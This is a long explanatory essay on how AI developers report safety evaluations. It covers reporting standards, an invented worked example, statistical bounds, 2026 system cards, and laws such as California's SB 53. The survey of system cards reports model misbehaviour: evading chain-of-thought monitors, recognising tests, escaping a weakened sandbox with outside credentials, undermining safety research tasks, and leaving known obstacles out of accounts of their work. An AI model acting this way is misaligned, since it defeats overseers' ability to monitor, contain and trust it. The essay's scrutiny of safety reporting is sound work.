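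Developers reporting on safeguard tests should above all say how hard the testers tried to break the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer in which a fictional developer lists its methods, including 47 jailbreaking techniques that its team developed over six weeks with 240 hours of work. Readers can use figures like these to judge whether the safeguards withstood an afternoon's effort or a serious campaign. xAI gave no such account for Grok 4, according to AI Lab Watch. Developers should also break the results down by type of harm. One version of the open model OLMo 2 came with a single safety score of 80.6, an average over six sets of test questions. That average could come from six scores near 80 or from five scores of 95 and one of 8.6.

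Outside evaluation adds confidence only if readers know its terms. A statement that independent experts tested a model could mean that a team spent six weeks with a version without safeguards and was free to publish, or that it had two days with the public product and needed the developer's permission to publish anything. Staufer and colleagues therefore ask about the evaluators' expertise, pay, access to the model, time and computing power, and any confidentiality agreement. They also ask how the developer chose the evaluators, because it might approach several and hire the one most likely to give a favourable verdict. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that the public rarely sees the contracts.

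### The decision and what follows it

The report should state what the developer concluded, who decided to release the model, and which results they relied on, so that readers can check the decision against the safety framework. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, because a few hours or days suggests a rushed judgement, and to describe any notable disagreement. In their sample answer, three of a safety team's eight core members dissent, each for a different reason, and a panel of outside experts backs the majority by two to one. Disagreements may be the most useful part of the report for a critical reader, because the people who ran the tests are likely to know where the case for release is weakest.

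Some risk always remains after safeguards are in place, and the report should describe it. The description should include a forecast, because users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, and a model just below a danger threshold on release day may later cross it. McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months and, for an open-weight model, over the next 12 to 24 months as well.

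The last item is a plan for monitoring the model and updating the report. Since findings can go out of date within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues want each one published with the conditions under which it holds, and want it to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Staufer and colleagues give examples of changes that could make a finding out of date, such as substantial further training or a new context of use, but found no such conditions in any of the 20 evaluation reports they examined. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a running public record of the safety flaws a developer has fixed, with an identification number for each. Dhar and colleagues want a form for challenging published claims, a named team to answer the challenges, and a timeline for the team's decisions.

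### One biology test, reported twice

STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting a single test. They cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's scores, the baselines (scores of people or other models, for comparison) and the interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues drew them up in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues don't think a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests unless it satisfies all the criteria.

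To see why they want so much detail, suppose a developer is about to release a model named Heron 2 and publishes the following statement.

> We tested Heron 2 on a demanding biology benchmark from outside experts. It scored below human experts, and we consider it safe to release.

Readers can't tell from this what the benchmark has to do with weapons, how hard the developer tried to get good answers, or how far below the experts the model scored. A full report on the same test might contain the details below.

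| Detail | Full report on Heron 2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Threat | A small group with undergraduate-level biology tries to grow a known dangerous virus. The test stands for the advice an experienced colleague would give when an experiment fails. |
| Limits of the test | The questions concern harmless organisms, and answering them in writing is easier than doing the laboratory work. |
| Tasks | 200 short-answer questions. Six microbiologists from an outside company wrote 214, and two others dropped 14 after disagreeing about the answers. The report prints one typical question and answer. |
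| Version and elicitation | A near-final version without refusal training, with web search. The team spent three weeks trying out prompts on 40 separate practice questions. The released version scored one percentage point lower. |
| Grading | Another company's model marked the answers against an expert key. Three biologists marked a random 200 of them again and agreed with 94% of its marks. |
| Repeated runs | Ten attempts at every question, or 2,000 answers |
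| Score and uncertainty | 41% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 48%. On 63% of questions, at least one of the ten answers was correct. |
| Human baselines | 20 microbiologists with doctorates scored 52% (interval 45% to 59%). Each answered 40 questions, with web access, 15 minutes per question and a bonus for high scores. Biology undergraduates scored 22%. |
| Model baseline | The developer's previous model scored 30%. |
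| Results that would change the decision | The developer gave its rule to a government institute before testing. If the top of the interval is below 45%, it releases the model without biology filters. If the average reaches that of the experts, it postpones the release. For anything in between, it releases the model with filters. |
| Decision | Release with biology filters. The safety team had nine days to consider the results. |

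The original statement was true, since Heron 2 did score below the experts. But readers would assume the model was safe because it lacked a dangerous ability. The full report shows that the developer could not rule that ability out and was relying on its filters, so the safeguard tests are now the most important evidence.

The interval of 34% to 48% reflects how much the score might have differed if the microbiologists had written a different 200 questions of the same kind. For a score *m* on *n* questions, it extends about 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*) on either side of the score, which here is 7 percentage points. The value of *n* is 200, the number of questions, rather than 2,000, the number of answers Heron 2 gave, because ten answers to the same question are less informative than answers to ten different questions. Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but more questions are needed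 to show whether the score applies beyond the test. A careless developer might use 2,000 for *n*, which would shrink the interval to between 39% and 43%, below the 45% limit, and would then release the model without filters.

Repeated runs are still useful. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases, because even one dangerous answer could matter. Heron 2 answered 63% of the questions correctly at least once in ten attempts. That is more than the experts scored, though the comparison is a little unfair because each expert had only one attempt. A user who could recognise the correct answer, perhaps by trying each one in a laboratory, would get more from the model than its average score suggests.

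The experts' working conditions affect the comparison too. Experts who are short of time or have no reason to try hard will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a model only with its predecessors can make it look less dangerous than it is, because each model looks slightly better than the last and readers may not notice when the series passes the level of a human expert. Readers also need to know which model did the grading, because automated graders can recognise models from their own family and grade them more generously.

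McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they committed to this before seeing the results. Without that commitment, a developer that expected a score of 35% and got 41% can decide afterwards that 41% is acceptable. The difficulty of the test also affects which conclusions a score can support. Written questions are easier than laboratory work, so a very low score would be good evidence that Heron 2 could not help much in a laboratory, while a high score would be much weaker evidence that it could.

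### What zero failures can show

Safeguard tests often end with a count of failures. Suppose that a developer sends a model 100 harmful prompts and it refuses every one. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

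(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The bound is therefore about 3% for 100 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Even 0.3% may be too high for a popular product. At that rate, a million harmful requests would produce 3,000 failures, and someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 26% chance of getting through at least once. The report should also say whether the developer left out any runs and why, because having one failure instead of none raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

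The trials have to be independent for the bound to hold. If a developer makes 1,000 prompts by rewording each of 100 prompts ten times, the test may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses one in five, the bound rises by a quarter, to 3.75/*n*.

The most important limit is that the bound applies only to the average failure rate on the population of prompts that the test sampled. If the developer tested 1,000 blunt requests in English, it has no bound for requests in Welsh, requests split into innocent-looking steps, or a jailbreak invented next month. Ordinary users may send prompts similar to those in the test, but attackers look for prompts that the developer didn't think of. A report that gives only the number of refusals is therefore much less useful than one that also describes where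 the prompts came from and includes a few examples.

### Where the three standards differ

The three standards would produce different documents about Heron 2. An EvalCard would give the biology test one row in a table, listing the benchmark, scoring method, prompt type and score of 41%. A reader could see within a minute which subjects and languages the developer had tested, whether anyone outside the company had assessed the model's risks, and where to send a complaint. But the card has no field for the experts' score or the 45% limit, so the reader could not tell whether 41% was good or bad.

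An Audit Card for the same test would mainly cover the people involved, including how the developer chose the outside company, who paid it and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues based the template on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It applies to any type of evaluation, including tests of deception, but leaves most of the technical detail to other standards. STREAM is the strongest of the three on that detail, but it covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues believe it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, but warn that following it is not enough for red-teaming or uplift studies.

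The standards also differ on where the information should go. Under STREAM, a detail counts only if it appears in the model report itself. A developer would get no credit for the experts' score if it only cited the original benchmark paper that contains it. Dhar and colleagues want reports to be quick to write and easy to read, so they allow links to longer documents. Staufer and colleagues let developers add the information to an existing system card instead of publishing a separate document.

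These approaches suit different readers. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said policymakers are short of time and usually read evaluation reports only at a high level, while other evaluators use them to reproduce and improve tests. A developer could serve both groups with a one-page summary like an EvalCard and links to STREAM-style details on the tests that influenced the release. There is little evidence yet on how well these formats work in practice. Dhar and colleagues say their format still needs testing with real users, and McCaslin and colleagues checked the consistency of theirs by having five people grade two reports.

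### What a developer may withhold

Developers may have good reasons to leave some details out of their documentation, though none of the reasons given here would justify hiding a bad score. Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the steps for modifying a pathogen or a reliable way around a model's safeguards. Developers may also need to keep test questions private, because future models could learn the answers in training, which would make their high scores meaningless. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) argues that a developer can publish one example question and still keep most of the benefit of a private test. McCaslin and colleagues also accept that developers may protect proprietary methods and the identities of individual graders.

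When a developer removes something, readers should be able to see that it is gone. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample exam question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the trait to be enhanced blacked out. The rest is intact, so readers can see that the question calls for a detailed laboratory procedure. In the sample answer, a note replaces the missing text and gives its length as four steps and about 600 words. Another note places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can tell what kind of task the model faced and how hard it was, but they learn nothing that would help them carry it out.

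If a developer has to withhold more than this, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report. They then give the developer the same credit as if it had published the details. A good redaction mark would say what kind of material is missing, how much, why, and who has seen it. In the report on Heron 2, it could look like this:

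> [Removed: the name of a virus and two laboratory steps, about 80 words. Reason: risk of weapons use. A government institute has read the full text and confirms that the question fits the threat described above.]

Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for whole audit reports, with a summary or redacted version for the public and the full text for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The value of an outside statement depends on what the outside body saw and checked. An institute that has confirmed the wording of one question has not confirmed that the whole test was sound. Even so, readers are much better off with a marked gap than with an unmarked one, as in xAI's model card for Grok 4.

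### Long reports and weak evidence

One objection is that longer reports can make weak evidence harder to find. In a report of hundreds of pages, like the recent ones from Anthropic and Google, a developer could bury one worrying result among forty reassuring ones, and most readers would never reach it. Long reports also take time to write. Staufer and colleagues concede that evaluators are often short of time and money already, and that more thorough reporting may leave less of both for testing.

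A reader with a checklist can notice when specific details are missing. Reed and colleagues used this approach on the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three models from spring 2025. All three reports were among the most detailed of their time.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemistry and biology scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts, so the scores looked like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. They acknowledge that the virology comparison is weaker because the experts answered a harder version of the test than the model did.

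OpenAI's report used the same virology test but didn't explain how choosing an easier question format might affect the result. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, recommends asking the model to identify every correct answer to a question. OpenAI asked for only one, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so there appeared to be no progress. When SecureBio tested the two models its own way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

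Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan and reason, which a single sample question would have made clear. They also found that none of the three developers had specified what results would have overturned its conclusions.

These examples support the case for structured reporting, though all three researchers had helped write STREAM and so had a stake in showing that it works. As a precaution, two of them graded most of the tests separately before the group settled disagreements, and they sent their findings to the companies for comment. The omissions they found are also easy for others to check.

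A checklist is much less useful against bad tests or false results. STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it accurately. Specialists could at least use that description to criticise the test. They could not use it to detect made-up figures, a problem that readers of Volkswagen's emissions data faced. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld its negative findings. Someone outside the company has to see the original records to find out.

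## What AI developers publish in practice

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship model with a detailed safety report. The other large developers also publish documents about their models, but the form and content vary. Almost every popular open-weight model has a model card, though the safety section is often little more than a warning that the model may produce harmful output.

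The table below compares ten developers. For five of them (Meta, xAI, Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek), it relies on Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the published documents on 28 models from nine developers into trading cards. A model's inclusion there means that its developer has published something about it, but that could be mostly benchmark scores. "Not checked" means that the comparison doesn't draw on the developer's own report for that point, so the developer may still have run the test and reported it.

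| Developer and model | Release and report | Risk areas tested | Numbers or only conclusions | Outside evaluators | Release decision explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Release November 9, 2026; report public by November 11 | Biology, cyberattacks, AI research, unintended behaviour, influence campaigns | Numbers | UK AI Security Institute, METR, Frontier Design | Yes |
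| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Both November 17, 2026 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, unintended behaviour | Numbers | SecureBio | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 4 Argon | Report came with the model, October 2026 | Not checked | Numbers, often hard to interpret | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.3 | Release September 2026; report date not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
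| xAI: Grok 4.6 | Release August 2026; report date not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral: Le Chaton Fat; Moonshot: Kimi K3; DeepSeek: V4-Pro | Listed under June, July and August 2026; report dates not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Alibaba; Z.ai | Not in the Free Systems index; not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

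### The November reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, with separate sections on OpenAI's internal use of them, the threats the company considered and its safeguards. In each risk area, the card separates the tests that OpenAI used to reach its decision from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI concluded that both models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first publicly released model to reach the High level in AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI.

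OpenAI also reported several ways in which the models had got worse. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the list from the card's opening summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found that the models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with reporting the jailbreak results plainly, but he thought the company had no plan to fix the monitoring problem.

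According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. In the November card, OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. The GPT-6.2 models may still be better at this than the withheld version, but customers who move from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra get a model that is worse in this respect, and they can learn that from the card.

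Anthropic had announced its own flagship eight days earlier, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and thezvi reviewed the system card two days later. In one test, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a program is supposed to stay inside. The model could solve most of the more than 1,800 scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

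That is a large improvement, but Anthropic also found that the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the drop may therefore come from the models recognising tests better. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, and said it also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

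Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said the company had tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for longer and with more kinds of evaluation than before. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* quotes her as saying that "pacing is not like pausing".

### What outside evaluators add

SecureBio, which created the virology test that OpenAI used for o3, published the dates of its work on OpenAI's new model in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later, and SecureBio published its summary on December 2.

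SecureBio tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards, including an unreleased version without biological safeguards and another with only the external filters switched off. The version without these filters initially refused few requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests from the start, so an evaluator with access only to the public product would have missed the weakness. Without the update, the model would rarely have refused such requests from a user who got past the filters.

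OpenAI also includes outside findings in its own cards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and of how well people can monitor the model. Another section covers alignment tests by Apollo Research, also an outside evaluator. The SecureBio report is more useful than a named credit in a card because it gives the dates, the versions and a problem that OpenAI had to fix.

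### Explanations and corrections around a release

On September 1, two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, which explained the model's classification and defined the Critical level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, with little human direction. OpenAI also published a short *Safety Overview* alongside the full card, for readers who want only the main findings.

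On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment to explain which tests it had built after training and to add that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. People who read the card on release day, including most journalists writing about the launch, did not see that caveat, though they can find it through the dated change log.

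Anthropic added a change log to its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication. Most entries are small fixes, such as correcting a figure label or adding a missing credit.

In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. The labels are vague, but readers can see which way the company's judgement moved and why.

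### How long the reports are

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts the next card at more than 200. A discussion in July 2026 gave page counts of 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, 26 for Google's document on Gemini 3 and 160 for a report from Meta, though these counts are second-hand.

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards, totaling about 476,000 words, collected for the Free Systems project. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The average across all 22 documents was about 21,600 words, so the model cards must be considerably shorter. Anthropic's reports were the longest on average. Free Systems lists OpenAI's longest report, for GPT-6 Astra, at 28,000 words, which is below the average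 for system cards.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a developer tested its model. A page count depends partly on how a company divides its material. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has 14 pages, or 231 with the separate safety report. In its Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reasoning behind its overall judgement on alignment, so counting only the card's pages understates how much the company published.

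A report's length also doesn't show which risks it covers in depth. In the GPT-6 Astra card, alignment and monitoring take up about 50 pages, and the section on dangerous capabilities doesn't begin until page 71. That may be a sensible use of space for a model that works for long periods on its own, but a reader interested in biological weapons will find much less on the subject than the card's length suggests. Some of the other material is routine, and Mowshowitz says he skips many passages that a card needs in case something goes wrong but that contain nothing unexpected.

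Two long reports may have few tests in common. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards contained dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Even when two developers used the same benchmark, they often chose different subsets of tasks, used different software around the model, or allowed it different amounts of reasoning. One well-described test with a human baseline can be more useful to a reader than many pages of such scores.

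### Two surveys of model cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) covers a much wider range of models than the flagships. It examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and recorded whether each card detailed, only mentioned or omitted each of 11 categories of information. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the metrics used to evaluate it. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially.

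Mamirov and colleagues find that many cards mention safety but few go into detail. This finding is better supported than their claim that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%". Of the categories for which they give a figure in the text, only interpretability, at about 20%, is below half. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output, and a developer can test a model's risks quite thoroughly without it.

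The model cards in the study used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and information about evaluation under 52. A person can usually tell when two headings mean the same thing, but the variation makes it hard for a regulator or customer to compare hundreds of cards automatically.

The study also scored the documentation of 50 models automatically, at a total cost of less than $3. A search tool looked for public information on each topic, and three language models labelled it as detailed, mentioned or absent. The majority label was used. Safety evaluation and critical risks made up 45% of the total score.

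The 50 models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116), out of a possible 200 on each topic, or four per model. The loss on deception is equivalent to 37 models having no information on it and the other 13 having full marks. For child safety, the equivalent is 29 models with no information.

xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta reached about 80% of the possible score, while most providers stayed below 60%. xAI's place in that group is surprising, given its record with Grok 4. Campsie and colleagues even say that Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI had published cards before then, including one for Grok 4.1 that Mamirov and colleagues read, so the disagreement is probably about what counts as extensive. The automated score rewards a developer for giving specific information on each topic. It doesn't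 measure whether the tests were any good, and a company that runs a simple test in every category can do very well. A failed search would also count against a developer that had published the information somewhere the tool didn't look.

The other survey covers only open-weight models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026.

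| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card in any form | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy (rules on what people may use the model for) | 106 | 21.2% |

The 75% figure is less encouraging than it sounds because Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords. They found terms for information security in 288 cards and terms for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256. The developers of over half of these models are unlikely to have tested them for help with weapons. A keyword search counts a warning the same as a test result, and Chae and colleagues say that safety sections frequently rely on general disclaimers. Such disclaimers don't describe how the developer tested the model, what failures it saw or what kinds of attack defeat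 the model's safety training.

Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and the quality of its documentation. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500 models in the sample (19.2%), contained fewer. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it, so someone who downloads a model may never learn that the policy exists.

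Many of the 500 models are also shaped by other models, for example through training on their output, and developers rarely disclose this consistently. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage" problem. As a result, a company that builds on an open-weight model can't tell whether the model refuses certain requests because of deliberate safety training or because it imitates another company's model.

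### Criticism of a 319-page card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), at the Norwegian research institute Simula, complained that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed a great deal but could still leave readers with the wrong impression. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documentation rather than the models, which nobody outside Anthropic could use at the time. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic had responded by shutting them down for everyone.

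According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers could not select. CAISS noted that similar practices are common at other developers. Outsiders therefore have difficulty confirming a model's strengths, and even more difficulty checking a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability, because their lower scores may just reflect smaller computing budgets.

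The more serious criticism, from CAISS, is that Anthropic disclosed unfavourable findings quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The card reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. It also reported that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material it processes) and at handling conversations about self-harm. CAISS called the quiet disclosure of these results the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model more favourably than the evidence justified.

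The criticism is plausible, but the sevenfold increase is hard to interpret because Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates. An increase from 0.1% to 0.7% would call for a different response than one from 10% to 70%. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the finding that CAISS used. CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considered the problem industry-wide.

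Anthropic was more open about declines in at least one later card. In the executive summary for Opus 5.5, it said the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. OpenAI also included the weaknesses of GPT-6.2 in its opening summary. Neither example shows that the companies were responding to CAISS.

CAISS made two complaints specific to Anthropic. The company had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores, though CAISS judged that it still disclosed more on this than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic had also added a background measure that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. This makes outside testing less reliable, because a tester who doesn't know about the measure could mistake a deliberate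 restriction for a lack of ability.

The measure is probably what Anthropic calls its "frontier LLM development safeguards". Anthropic says in its June 11 change log that an earlier version of the card described the initial version of these safeguards. That entry predates the CAISS analysis, so it is not a reply to it.

### Which practices are industry norms

Developers across the industry, including open-weight developers, normally publish some kind of card for their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually publish a safety report at or near the release of a flagship model, though all three have had gaps or delays with particular models. Meta and xAI also publish documents on their flagship models, but the evidence here is too thin to tell whether those documents are comparable.

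Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also routinely assess whether their most capable models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and compare the results with thresholds in their own frameworks. This can fairly be called a norm among the leading developers. The survey of open-weight models is not evidence of an industry-wide norm, because a model card can contain the relevant keywords without reporting any tests.

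Anthropic and OpenAI have the best-documented record of publishing dated change logs, prominently admitting that a model has got worse, and naming outside evaluators who report their own findings. Google or Meta may do some of this too. SecureBio's work for OpenAI is the clearest case of an evaluator testing a model without its safeguards, getting a problem fixed before release, and then publishing an account.

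Even these companies do not appear to normally state in advance which result would change the release decision. Reed and colleagues found no such statement in the 2025 reports they read, and thezvi's question about Anthropic's upper biological threshold suggests that little had changed by November 2026.

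## What pledges and laws require developers to publish

Until 2025, a developer that released a model without a safety report was at worst breaking a promise. Now it may also be breaking a law, depending on which duties the law imposes. Pledges and laws can require a developer to test its models for dangers, to report the results to an authority (usually in confidence), or to publish them. Most are much stronger on one of these duties than on the others.

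| Instrument | Test | Report to an authority | Publish | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | Share information on risks with governments | A report on each significant new model within scope | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Share details unsuitable for the public, "as appropriate" | A safety framework and some account of its use | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for the most capable models | Full report on each such model | A summary, in some cases | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
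| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Risks of internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | A safety framework and a report with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly as the developer's own framework provides | Risks of internal use; serious incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
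| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in California, plus yearly compliance audits from 2028 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Binding |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None reported | None reported | Voluntary |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted voluntary commitments drawn up with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, and to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities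 if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

The commitments cover only models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every flagship model since then, as well as GPT-4.1. If it means the day of each release, they cover only models more powerful than any already released. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not reporting on GPT-4.1. The text also sets no deadline, so a company that publishes three weeks after release can still claim to have met the commitments.

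Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), none of which had joined the White House pledge. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised "public transparency" about how they carried this out, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The text doesn't mention a report on each model, so xAI, which had signed only this pledge when it released Grok 4, had made a much vaguer promise than Google. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither pledge.

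Neither pledge has a penalty or a body that rules on disputes. Critics can publicly accuse a company of breaking a pledge, as they did over several of the releases described earlier, and the company can reply that they have misread it.

### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turned part of this practice into law. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

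Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items would show whether anyone had tested the model for help with weapons.

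In their transparency reports, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report. The statute doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, and it encourages but doesn't require developers to match the best industry practice. The two-sentence statement about the invented Heron 2 model, with a line each on outside evaluators and other steps, might be enough for the biology test.

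The law requires testing only indirectly. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and internal use of its models. But the law doesn't specify any tests. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that commits to a test in its framework must run it.

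SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Much of a typical system card, such as the results on bias, child safety and conversations about self-harm, therefore goes beyond what the law requires.

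Developers may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. This resembles the redaction mark suggested earlier for Heron 2, but nobody outside the company has to read the removed material.

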